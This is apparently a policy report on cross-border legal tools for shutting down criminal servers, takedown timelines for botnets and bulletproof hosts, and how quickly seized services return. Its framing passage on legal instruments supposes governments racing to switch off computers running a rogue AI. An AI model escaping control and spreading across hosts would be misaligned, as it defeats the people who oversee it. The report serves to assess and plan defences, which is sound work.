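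The orders also cover only data that a provider has already stored, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes, so investigators can't use them to watch a botnet's live traffic. A bulletproof host would probably ignore an order. But many such hosts rent capacity from ordinary companies, which have a good reason to comply because the maximum penalty is 2% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

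The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* (the Budapest Convention) would extend some of this cooperation beyond the EU. It provides for direct requests to foreign service providers and registrars, joint investigation teams and fast assistance in emergencies. The protocol needs one more ratification to enter into force, and will then bind only the countries that have ratified it.

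The *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* has an emergency procedure for when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Hungary wants emergency requests sent to a cooperation centre at its national police headquarters, and Costa Rica will accept them at its round-the-clock contact point. Both want a copy sent through official channels at the same time. Using these contacts would avoid a wait at the ministry, but the receiving country would still decide whether to help.

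The UN Convention against Cybercrime is much further from taking effect. So far only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. Russia and China, which have never joined the Budapest Convention, have signed it, but the United States has not. According to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, the convention is meant to help countries investigate cybercrime and obtain electronic evidence. Governments haven't agreed on rules for the meetings where they would oversee it, yet some already want to add a protocol.

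One Chinese proposal for that protocol could make companies liable for providing technical support to criminals if they "should have known" what the service was for. That standard would have made it easier to convict CyberBunker's staff of aiding their customers, but it could also make ordinary hosts liable for carelessness. Russia wants to add offences such as extremism, along with more surveillance and undercover powers. The EU and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law first.

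| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | in force, 82 parties in June | preserving, searching and seizing data on request | Council of Europe |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | applies in 26 of 27 member states | ordering stored data directly from providers | McCann FitzGerald |
| Second Additional Protocol | not in force, 52 signatories and 4 of the 5 ratifications needed | faster evidence requests, including in emergencies | Council of Europe |
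| UN Convention against Cybercrime | not in force, 96 signatories and 3 of the 40 ratifications needed | sharing evidence of serious crimes | Propp (2026) |

None of these instruments has a dedicated procedure for disabling computers abroad in an emergency. The Budapest Convention comes closest. Its members must give their own police the power to seize computers and make data on them inaccessible, and they must help one another with searches and seizures. One state can therefore ask another to seize a server, which also stops it from running. The Second Additional Protocol's emergency route could probably speed up such a request, but the request must be part of a criminal investigation and identify what to seize.

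These conditions would be awkward for governments trying to stop a rogue AI, because they would need the computers switched off first and could collect evidence later. Germany's new law suits that order better, at least for computers in Germany. France and the Netherlands already have comparable powers or are preparing them, according to a Bundesrat statement on the German bill. If enough countries pass such laws, a government that finds dangerous computers abroad could warn the government there and leave the shutdown to local police, who would not need a finished criminal case or a foreign warrant.

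## How long does a takedown take?

Police usually spend years preparing a takedown and a day or two carrying it out. They have to find the servers, prove a crime, get legal authority and agree on a date with other countries. The companies that connect a host to the internet can skip most of these steps. In November 2008, a reporter contacted two of them with evidence about McColo, a Californian host that served some of the world's largest botnets, and they disconnected it about a day later. Worldwide spam fell by more than half and took about four months to return to its previous level.

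A government that only wanted to stop the machines could skip some of the steps too. How much time it would save depends on which steps take the longest.

### When the clock starts

Lead times are hard to compare because sources measure them from different events. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI's Emotet investigation began with a North Carolina school district that the malware hit in 2017. The German investigation began in August 2018. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency spent nearly two years helping to map the botnet. The lead time for the January 2021 takedown therefore ranges from just under two years to more than three, depending on the starting point.

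The state police began looking into CyberBunker's bunker in 2014 after a local tip. *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* (2019), an article on a website about German bunkers, describes almost five years of analysing data and five months of planning the raid.

In November 2026 police seized more than 100 servers that allegedly hosted fake investment websites. Muncaster (2026), in *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Investigation*, dates the investigation from 2022, when a German couple complained that they couldn't withdraw their money. But investigators only discovered the company behind the websites through evidence from searches in May 2025, according to Markovic (2026), in *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud*. Measured from those searches, the takedown took less than 18 months.

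The FBI has not published when its Qakbot investigation began. Its list of infected computers covers September 2022 to 15 June 2023, but the earlier entries may come from the operators' own records. The investigation must have lasted at least ten weeks, the time between the end of that list and the takedown. A year or more seems more likely, given how deeply the FBI had penetrated the botnet.

Avalanche was a network of servers that hosted more than two dozen kinds of malware. German police and prosecutors investigated it for more than four years before a single day of action on 30 November 2016, according to Interpol's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016). Interpol counts 30 participating countries, while the US Department of Justice (2016) counts more than 40.

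The McColo takedown started with Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, who spent four months collecting evidence from security companies, according to Claburn (2008) in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*. Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* dates his first contact with the upstream providers to the Monday of the week they cut McColo off.

Two call-centre fraud cases are useful comparisons, although they depended less on seizing servers. Police investigated one from 2018 until a joint action in November 2022, according to Diplomat Magazine. The other, an Austrian and Albanian case, lasted more than two years, according to CDE Almería's *International investigation supported by Europol and Eurojust dismantles online fraud criminal network*.

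| Operation | Lead time | What starts the clock | Execution | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | 4 months | a reporter starts collecting evidence | about 1 day | 1 | Claburn, Dark Reading |
| Avalanche, 2016 | more than 4 years | German investigation begins | 1 day | 30 or more | Interpol |
| CyberBunker, 2019 | nearly 5 years | state police look into the bunker | 1 evening | 4 | *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur*, CoinDesk |
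| Emotet, 2021 | about 2 years 5 months | German investigation begins | 1 day, then 3 months until deletion | 8 | BornCity, Eurojust |
| Call-centre fraud, 2022 | about 4 years | investigations begin | 2 days | 8 | Diplomat Magazine |
| Qakbot, 2023 | at least 10 weeks, probably a year or more | no public start date | 4 days until the announcement | 7 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Albanian call centres, 2026 | more than 2 years | start not defined | unclear | 2 | CDE Almería |
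| StealC, second action, 2026 | about 5 months | first takedown, in June | unclear | 9 | Martin |
| Investment-fraud servers, 2026 | 4 years, or under 18 months | a victim's complaint, or the searches that exposed the supplier | 1 day | 7 | Muncaster, Markovic |

The execution phase of a takedown is short even when the target is large. In Operation Endgame in May 2024, seven countries acted against several major malware families in two days, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024).

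### Where the time goes

Police rarely publish how long each step took, but the accounts of these cases give some idea.

**Detection** mostly happens before the lead times in the table begin, so they understate how long the criminals were in business. Emotet first appeared in 2014, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021), four years before German prosecutors opened their case.

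**Mapping** means finding the servers and working out how they depend on one another. Emotet's servers kept changing, as Bertram notes, so investigators had to keep updating their map. In the investment-fraud case, police mapped the network partly by raiding it. They used evidence from the first searches, in 2022, to identify seven more suspects, including call-centre managers, and the searches in 2025 led them to the website supplier. Authorities need a map even if they don't want to prosecute anyone, although a rough one may be enough if a single company can disconnect everything.

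Gathering **proof fit for court** is the easiest step to drop. Prosecutors have to show who ran a service and what those people knew, which was the main difficulty with CyberBunker, but police can switch off a server without proving either. The FBI disabled Qakbot in August 2023, about 20 months before a grand jury indicted the botnet's alleged leader. The FBI needed only probable cause to get its warrant, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

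Legal requests can be quick within one country. A US judge signed the warrant for the Qakbot uninstaller on 21 August 2023 and the warrants for the US servers and the cryptocurrency on 23 August, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Resources*. The operation began on 25 August. The FBI had asked for 14 days to distribute its files, at any time of day or night. It also asked to delay notifying the computers' owners for up to 30 days after it finished, because early notice could let Qakbot's administrators destroy evidence or flee.

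Requests to other countries can take months. If authorities only wanted to stop the machines, they could leave out requests to copy drives or hand over customer records, but they would still need the other country to switch off the machines or let someone else do it.

**Preparing for a common action day** takes many meetings. Investigators in the 2022 call-centre case held 13 coordination meetings through Eurojust and seven operational meetings through Europol. Some planning serves the prosecution, such as choosing an evening when the CyberBunker suspects would all be out. But authorities would need a common date for a scattered botnet even if they planned no arrests, because its operators could otherwise repair it. The Record reported that in the Qakbot operation, Latvian police took down servers on the day the FBI began.

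Testing the software, as the FBI did before the Qakbot operation, also takes time, but skipping it would be unwise because it protects the computers' owners.

### McColo, 2008

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California, but the people who controlled it were in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Its customers included fake pharmacies and sites with child abuse images. Most importantly, it hosted the command-and-control servers of six major spam botnets.

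Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years, but complaints had no effect. Datamation's *McColo and the Difficulty of Fighting Spam* says the company had "managed to string along its upstream providers". Earlier articles by Krebs had led network companies to cut off other hosts, including the Russian Business Network in November 2007 and Atrivo, also in California, in 2008, according to the investigative journalists' association IRE (2008).

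In November 2008 Krebs took his findings on McColo to its two upstream providers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. Hurricane Electric's marketing director, Benny Ng, told him the company looked into the problem, saw its size and ended all its connections to McColo "within the hour". Global Crossing also withdrew its service but declined to comment. A product manager at the email security company IronPort saw the connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on 11 November, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*.

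No police force seized anything. The servers were still running in San Jose, but the infected computers could no longer reach them to get orders to send spam.

Estimates of the fall in spam vary with the method of counting. Spamhaus, which counted attempts to deliver spam, saw a fall of about 60%. The reporting service SpamCop also recorded a 60% fall, from an average of 30.1 messages a second over the previous month to 11.9 in the day after the cut-off. IronPort reported 66%, according to *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008), and Google (2009) reported 70%. Other companies published figures as low as 5%. Spamhaus thinks they counted only the spam left after blocklists had removed most of the botnets' messages.

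Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, independently confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses for some of these customers. It had blocked as many as 900,000 such messages on some days before the disconnection, but only about 50,000 a day afterward. The remaining spam also varied much less from day to day, which suggests that a few large senders had caused the earlier swings.

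On Saturday 15 November, McColo bought a connection to get back online through a reseller that used the network of Telia, a European company. The botnets resumed sending spam until Telia cancelled the route a few hours later. By then, some of the command-and-control servers were already moving to hosts in Russia.

By January 2009 Google measured 156% more spam than in November. If the November level was 30% of normal, spam had recovered to about 77% of its earlier volume. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that it was fully back by the second half of March. The takedown had required four months of evidence gathering and reduced spam for about as long.

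Spam recovered faster after later disconnections. MxToolbox's *Spam and Virus Trends from Google Postini* (2010), which republishes Google's data, reports that spam recovered within a month after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and within two days after another host, Real Host, went down. An operator with AI tools might move servers even faster. Google suspected that spammers had learned from McColo and were building more robust botnets that didn't depend on one provider.

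The quick disconnection also had a drawback for the police. Nobody secured the servers as evidence beforehand, and Spamhaus assumed that the disconnection had sidelined any criminal investigations into McColo's customers.

Police can combine server seizures with abuse notices to hosting providers. During the Avalanche operation, they seized 39 servers and got another 221, or 85% of the total, taken offline through notices. But notices work only with providers that act on complaints, and disconnecting one host does little against a botnet with scattered relays, such as Emotet.

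### Are states slow, or do they choose to wait?

Slow coordination between governments does not seem to be the main cause of the long lead times, because the table shows no tendency for operations with more countries to take longer. CyberBunker has the longest lead time, although all its important servers were in one German building. Nine countries acted against StealC for the second time only about five months after the first operation, though earlier investigative work probably explains much of that speed. Nine cases are too few to rule out a modest effect of coordination.

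Private companies weren't always quick either. McColo's upstream providers acted within about a day of hearing from Brian Krebs of The Washington Post, but they had kept the host connected through years of complaints. Measured from the first warnings, McColo's lead time would be similar to those of the police operations.

The other explanation is that police chose to wait so they could collect evidence. It fits CyberBunker well, because police could probably have had the bunker disconnected years before they raided it.

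This explanation fits Emotet less well. British investigators spent nearly two years mapping its servers, and the whole German case lasted only about five months longer. Investigators gathered evidence from many of the same servers they were mapping, so the two tasks are hard to separate. Still, police not seeking a trial would probably have saved only months.

Low priority may explain part of the delay in every case. A five-year investigation is not five years of full-time work, and police seldom say how many officers were on a case. None of these operations was an emergency in which each extra day could kill many people. With enough staff and judges on call, authorities could probably disconnect a host at a known address within days if its upstream providers or the local police cooperated. They would probably still need months to map a network as complicated as Emotet, because the work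 depends on watching traffic and following leads that sometimes turn up nothing.

### Investigations missing from the table

The table includes only operations that reached a takedown, which makes police look faster than they are. Suppose police open ten investigations. Four end in a takedown after three years, and the other six are still open after six years. A table of takedowns would show a lead time of three years, even though most of the investigations have already lasted twice as long.

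Some of the missing investigations will never produce a takedown, because the police ran out of leads or the servers were in a country that wouldn't help. Others may take a very long time. Sality's peer-to-peer version was about 18 years old when CrowdStrike and US authorities disrupted it in 2026, although nobody has published when they started work on it.

The table is also biased in the other direction because it leaves out quick removals. Hosting companies routinely remove criminal customers after an ordinary complaint, and they have no reason to announce it. The table is therefore a better guide to how long police take with difficult targets than to how long it takes to get a typical criminal server offline.

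## What happens when the host is out of reach?

Many operators of bulletproof hosts live in Russia, which rarely extradites its citizens. Western police can't arrest them at home or search their offices, so they target what the hosts have in other countries, such as servers, suppliers and domain names.

Western authorities acted against five hosts of this kind between February 2025 and October 2026. Sanctions had little visible effect by themselves, but Dutch investigators later used them as grounds to arrest two men suspected of helping a sanctioned host. Seizing rented servers did more immediate damage, but customers could usually rent elsewhere, sometimes from the old host's former resellers.

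### What authorities can do from abroad

Governments can impose sanctions on a host without a trial. Sanctions freeze the host's assets in the countries that impose them and forbid people and companies there to do business with it. They don't switch anything off, so they work only if data centres, upstream providers and payment companies drop the host.

Prosecutors can charge the operators in their absence. Сизов (2026) notes in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках* that an arrest is unlikely while the suspects stay in Russia, but police have caught high-profile suspects who travelled to countries that cooperate with the United States. Authorities can also seize the host's domain name, but this leaves its servers running.

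Police can seize servers in any country that cooperates, and many criminal servers are in such countries. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) counted 4,244 botnet command-and-control servers in the United States, 1,595 in the Netherlands and 1,170 in Germany, but only 471 in Russia, in the first half of 2026. These counts understate Russia's importance because they treat a replaceable relay the same as a server at the top of a botnet. DanaBot's most important servers, for example, were in Russia.

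### Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, for allegedly supporting the ransomware gang LockBit. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week, according to Martin (2026) in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. The short gap gave Zservers little time to move its customers off the Dutch machines.

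The US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, and its leaders on 1 July 2025. Intel 471 reports that Aeza had hosted ransomware, three password stealers and a criminal marketplace called BlackSprut. Aeza's network of suppliers survived the sanctions, according to Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected*.

Some of Aeza's internet connections ran through Germany. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* places Aeza and Virtualine in a cluster of suspect hosts around aurologic, a German company that sells data centre space and internet connections. US sanctions generally don't bind a German company that does business outside the United States, so other governments would have had to sanction Aeza too to cut those connections.

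Alexander Volosovik, the operator of the bulletproof host Media Land, used the name Yalishanda on criminal forums. Intel 471 had known his real name since 2017, and Brian Krebs profiled him in KrebsOnSecurity's *Meet the World’s Biggest ‘Bulletproof’ Hoster* (2019). The United States, Britain and Australia did not sanction Media Land until November 2025.

US prosecutors secretly indicted Volosovik and two other Russians in 2024. They made the charges public on 14 July 2026, alleging that the three had helped criminals attack banks, hospitals and other organisations, with losses of more than $62 million, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. The US State Department offered a $10 million reward for information about them, and the EU had imposed its own sanctions the day before.

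By then Volosovik was already in legal trouble in Russia. In late April 2026 a customer complained on a criminal forum that Volosovik's service had been down for several days, and the forum banned him. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record dated 30 April about an appeal against his house arrest. The case concerned illegal payment instruments and financial fraud, so the Russian authorities were apparently not acting against him because of the attacks on Western companies.

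Much of Yalishanda's infrastructure kept working without him. His service used fast flux, a technique that keeps changing which rented relay a domain name leads to. Intel 471 tracked 2,240 customer domains that had been active before the outage. In June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still led to known Yalishanda infrastructure. That is about 80% of the domains still active, which is the figure Intel 471 gives, and 52% of the original list.

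More than a third of the domains had become inactive. Phishing sites rarely last long, so many of these might have disappeared anyway. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may have been maintaining the remaining servers, or that customers kept using what they had already set up.

### How Stark Industries changed hands

Stark Industries Solutions was registered in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was mainly a brand for PQ.Hosting, the hosting company of two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti. Pro-Russian groups soon used it heavily to attack European websites.

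A host's customers depend on its internet addresses, and a regional registry records which company holds each block of them. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) uses these records to reconstruct how Stark's business survived EU sanctions:

1. In April 2025 Stark transferred address blocks used in Russia to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company registered two months earlier.
2. On 8 May, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reported from a leaked document that the EU planned to sanction the brothers.
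3. On 13 May a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in the registry. By 16 May it held the autonomous system number that identified Stark's network.
4. On 20 May the EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers. The decision mentioned PQ.Hosting but did not sanction it.
5. On 29 May PQ.Hosting announced that it no longer existed and that a new business, THE.Hosting, had taken over its assets and services. The legal entity behind THE.Hosting was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. Stark's address blocks began moving to WorkTitans the same day.
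6. By 24 June WorkTitans had its own autonomous system number.

One block of 256 addresses went from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus and then to WorkTitans. When a whole block moves, customers can keep their servers and addresses while the company named on the contract changes. Accounts linked to one email address controlled the registry records of UFO Hosting, PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans, which suggests that someone coordinated the transfers. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective".

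*Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*, by the security company ELLIO, describes the same move using data from the company's decoy servers, which record attempted attacks. Traffic from Stark's old network faded out in the autumn of 2025, while the WorkTitans network first appeared in August and was producing more than two million scanning sessions a month by November.

The sanctions had also missed MIRhosting, a Dutch company that provided one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reported this in September and found that the founder of WorkTitans had close ties to MIRhosting.

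On 18 May 2026, about a year after the sanctions, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested the men who ran the two companies. Investigators searched three businesses and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. The men are suspected of violating EU sanctions (The Record, *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*). According to the law firm Willkie (2026), FIOD believes that WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned host and that the second company connected its servers to the internet.

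Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting, denies wrongdoing. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions and that the transfer was not meant to evade them. The registry shows addresses moving to WorkTitans only after the sanctions, but it doesn't record who owned the hardware. The date of the transfer would matter less if prosecutors could show that the Neculiti brothers still benefited from the business after the sale.

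The sanctions didn't stop Stark, but they probably made it easier to build a case against its Dutch partners. In the CyberBunker trial, prosecutors failed to prove that the staff knew enough about particular customers' crimes. In a sanctions case, they have to prove that the suspects supplied a sanctioned business, whatever its customers were doing.

After the seizure, customers whose servers were in the two data centres received a notice that their data could not be recovered. But ELLIO's decoys recorded attacks from 20 addresses on the WorkTitans network on the day of the raid and from 32 addresses two days later. By 26 May, about a third of the address ranges ELLIO had recently seen in use were offline. The rest still worked, and none of the offline ranges had reappeared on another network.

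ELLIO concluded that the operation had "shrunk, not relocated". This is reasonable for the first week, but the traffic ELLIO saw is little evidence of how many customers left, because a few busy scanners could have produced all of it. Some servers may also have been outside the Netherlands, since in August 2025 the WorkTitans network was announcing addresses listed in Latvia, Portugal, and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

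### Virtualine and the Limburg servers

In October 2026, US authorities seized the domain of Virtualine, one of the busiest hosts for criminals. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs found that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit money paid that year to the bulletproof hosts the company tracked (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine, and ransomware for nearly 5%.

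The US Department of Justice did not name Virtualine's operators or announce any charges. Virtualine could presumably direct customers to a new website, because it also advertised on criminal forums.

On 27 October, the day the department announced the seizure, Dutch police took about 50 servers from a data centre in the southern province of Limburg. They said the servers belonged to a bulletproof host, which they didn't name, and that they now had information on more than 3,000 of its customers. The next day, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* that nobody had confirmed a link to Virtualine.

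The two cases are probably the same. The FBI and German police took part in the Limburg investigation, and the Justice Department credited Dutch and German authorities with helping against Virtualine. Both hosts are also accused of supporting phishing and the distribution of child abuse images. But the same agencies often work together on several hosts at once, so this is not proof.

If the Limburg servers were Virtualine's, the police got much more than a domain name, because customer records can lead to further suspects. But Virtualine was still running when the Justice Department made its announcement.

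### What MaxiDed's records show

Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, in May 2018. They recovered its internal database, which covered more than seven years of orders and payments, and gave researchers access. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) used the database for the first detailed study of a bulletproof hosting business from the inside.

MaxiDed had no network or addresses of its own. It ran a web shop where 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies. A merchant found a server on a company's public sales page, listed it at a higher price and ticked the kinds of abuse the customer could use it for, such as spamming or scanning. The merchant rented the server only after the customer had paid. MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale price.

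If the hosting company noticed the abuse and switched the server off, the customer lost the remaining rent, so customers with the riskiest uses typically rented for only a month at a time. MaxiDed would set up a replacement for an extra fee. Most servers didn't need one, because in every risk category hosting companies shut down at most 23% of the abuse-tolerant servers early.

MaxiDed's servers came from 394 hosting companies, most of which probably didn't know they were supplying it. Researchers checked a sample of server addresses at 22 reputable companies, and for 76% of them, public records named only the hosting company. None of the records mentioned MaxiDed. Someone investigating an attack from one of these addresses would have found an ordinary business with many lawful customers.

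MaxiDed was also willing to supply servers in the United States or the EU. Before the takedown, one of the researchers posed as a customer who wanted to control a botnet and asked for servers there, and MaxiDed's staff sent several offers.

A typical virtual server from MaxiDed cost $35 a month if it allowed abuse and $25 if it didn't. Over seven years the business took in $3.4 million but made a profit of only about $280,000, or roughly $20 per server order, before paying for staff and offices. The profit would have been about $680,000 if the owners had paid for the servers they used for their own file-sharing site.

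Two merchants made 70% of the sales of abuse-tolerant servers. (The paper's discussion puts their share at 94%, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure for the five largest merchants.) They would have been good targets, but nobody outside the business, including customers, knew they existed. Noroozian and colleagues expected the merchants to survive the takedown with small losses and move to another marketplace.

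### Former resellers take over

Intel 471 described a similar pattern in August 2026. It found that arrests, sanctions and seizures had broken up a market that a few veterans used to dominate, and newer hosts, some run by former resellers, were taking on the displaced customers.

The clearest example is a forum user called reming, who allegedly used to resell Yalishanda's service. After Yalishanda's outage in April 2026, reming launched a separate fast-flux service, which soon hosted hundreds of domains, many used for phishing. A reseller can do this quickly because customers already know him and he knows which data centres are easy to rent from.

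Other examples are weaker. A host called fluxy used some of the same infrastructure as Yalishanda, but it launched in late March, before the outage, and its operator may have been just another customer. A third newcomer, Otus, had been advertising since 2023.

Intel 471's count of Yalishanda's customer domains also shows that most of the surviving ones hadn't moved by June. Among those that had, the most common destination was Cloudflare, a large and lawful internet company, which received 84 domains. Some others went to Amazon and DigitalOcean. The finding about resellers is therefore good evidence that replacements appear quickly, but it doesn't show that most customers went to them.

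### Does a fragmented market cost criminals more?

Breaking up the market achieves little if customers can easily switch hosts. Noroozian and colleagues thought that even a small increase in costs might have made a business like MaxiDed unsustainable, because its profits were so thin. A market of small hosts could also be riskier and less convenient for criminals. Intel 471 expects newcomers to have weaker security, which makes them easier to investigate. Customers lose time when a host disappears, and they have to trust a stranger with their next advance payment. Those who move to a company like Cloudflare run a higher risk of detection.

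There is little sign so far that prices have risen. The former reseller reming charged $80 per domain and promised better reliability for the same price as earlier services. Spare supply may be keeping prices steady. MaxiDed's records show that customers bought only about 20% of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer, so losing one seller would not have caused a shortage.

Thin profits may also matter less than they seem to. MaxiDed's owners made about $4.4 million from a file-sharing site that ran on its servers, so they had a reason to keep hosting even at a loss. Some customers would also pay much more than $35. MaxiDed's riskiest packages cost 3.5 times as much as its ordinary ones, and Emotet's operators could afford about $250,000 a year for infrastructure.

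Fragmentation also makes work harder for the police, who could investigate Media Land as one large target but may need a separate investigation for each of its successors. Spamhaus expects botnet servers to move to other networks, with no lasting decline in their number, because criminals still want as many as before.

Breaking up the market has probably made criminal hosting less reliable but not much more expensive. A sudden outage can spare some people an attack, but that is a modest result for years of work.

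Intel 471 thinks a lasting effect depends on disrupting what all these hosts need, including payments and the ordinary companies that rent them servers. Payment companies put pressure on MaxiDed, which found PayPal increasingly hard to use from 2015 and gave it up in early 2018. By then it had added eight cryptocurrencies. Server rental companies would be harder to do without, but there are many of them. Half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold came from 15 companies, and it had 379 other companies available.

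## How often do disabled services come back?

Criminal services often reopen within days or months of a takedown, many with far fewer customers. No agreed figure exists for how often this happens. The best measurements are of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline.

### Sites that sell attacks by subscription

Researchers call these sites booters. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and typical customers are young and not very technical, such as pupils who want to disrupt an online exam. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 large booters, which took about half of all working booters offline. US authorities seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters, on 5 May 2023.

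*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed both waves with unusually good data. Visitors to the seized sites landed on a page the researchers ran, which had logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. A commercial web-statistics service estimated how many people visited the original sites before the seizures and how many visited the replacements. The researchers also monitored the booters' Telegram channels to see when each service reopened.

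The researchers measured attacks using alerts from customers of the network company NETSCOUT and two networks of decoy servers, which imitate the badly configured machines that booters exploit to amplify their traffic. They also visited 207 booters every Monday to collect the running attack totals that most of them publish as advertising. Using a statistical model, they compared each week's attacks with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

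Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. Most of the returning sites kept their old name and changed only the domain ending, for instance from .com to .net.

The operators also seem to have learned from the first wave. The median time from registering a new domain name to having a working site fell from eight hours to two. They relied less on US registrars, which had sold 88% of the domain names seized in December but only 69% of those seized in May.

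The 100% return rate after the second wave overstates how often booters come back in general, because police were mostly hitting operators who had already shown that they would rebuild. Nine of the 11 booters had lost a domain in December and returned.

### Why a quick return can still be a loss

The reopened sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones had. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post by the same researchers, reports that the reopened sites' combined traffic was trivial by the end of September 2023.

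Operators could reopen easily because they could buy a new domain name and had often kept their servers. Returning was harder for customers, who had to find the new address. Searches mostly turned up news about takedowns and legal warnings, and a popular site that listed working booters had shut down after the first wave. The new addresses appeared on Telegram, but only people who followed the right channel saw them. Many operators had also erased their records for safety, so returning customers had to register again.

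About 75% of the internet addresses that reached the researchers' page had tried only one seized site, which suggests that many customers knew of only one booter. Some resellers' software kept sending attack orders to the seized sites for months, apparently because the resellers hadn't noticed the seizures.

Britain's National Crime Agency made it riskier to look for a replacement by setting up fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. The fake sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but the agency revealed them in March 2023, which gave customers a reason to suspect any unfamiliar booter.

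The drop in attacks was smaller and lasted six weeks at most. Vu and colleagues estimated it at 20% to 40% after the first wave, although the raw weekly counts fell by between 18% in the booters' own figures and about half in one decoy network. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four data sets.

Some of the first drop may also have been seasonal. Two of the four data sets show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

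Attacks recovered even though the reopened sites did not. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves of takedowns, and new small ones opened. Some former customers may have switched to these services or found other ways to attack.

The December 2022 operation failed if the aim was to keep the sites closed, since half of them reopened. It did much better at separating those sites from their customers. The victims of attacks saw an improvement for six weeks at most.

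### What happened to botnets and malware services

Botnets and malware services usually have more to rebuild than a website does, but some have been almost as quick.

Lumma, a password stealer that its operators rent to other criminals, lost about 2,300 domains in May 2025. The operators said police had remotely wiped their central server but had not seized it. By July, Lumma was running at close to its former level, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the operators had also moved some domains from Cloudflare to other providers, including Russian ones, which may be less willing to work with police. *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender saw a new surge the following winter.

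DanaBot took longer to come back. According to the security company ZeroFox, researchers saw a new version on 10 November 2025, just under six months after US agents seized its servers. *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the operators had set up new command-and-control servers and cryptocurrency wallets. Neither source gives the number of infected machines, so DanaBot may have come back at a small fraction of its old size.

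The loader Latrodectus was another target in May 2025. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* linked it to 370 command-and-control servers in the second half of 2025, ranking it 14th among malware families. In the first half of 2026, it dropped out of the top 20, so it had at most 65 servers, the number for the family in 20th place.

A botnet can survive an incomplete takedown for years. TrickBot survived attacks in October 2020 and helped rebuild Emotet a year later. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that TrickBot was still on the police's list of targets in May 2025.

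Chinese state-backed hackers used the KV botnet, a network of thousands of hacked routers and firewalls, to spy on American critical infrastructure. Researchers exposed it in December 2023, and US authorities acted against it that winter. Its main cluster, which carried the hackers' traffic, then became largely defunct, but a second cluster called JDY, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, kept running and grew.

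Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that the JDY botnet had more than 1,500 devices in 2026, up from a low of about 650 in January 2024. JDY used to consist entirely of two Cisco router models, but it now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers, so replacing those two models would no longer eliminate it.

StealC was the quickest to face a second takedown. Police removed another 102 servers five months after the first, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026).

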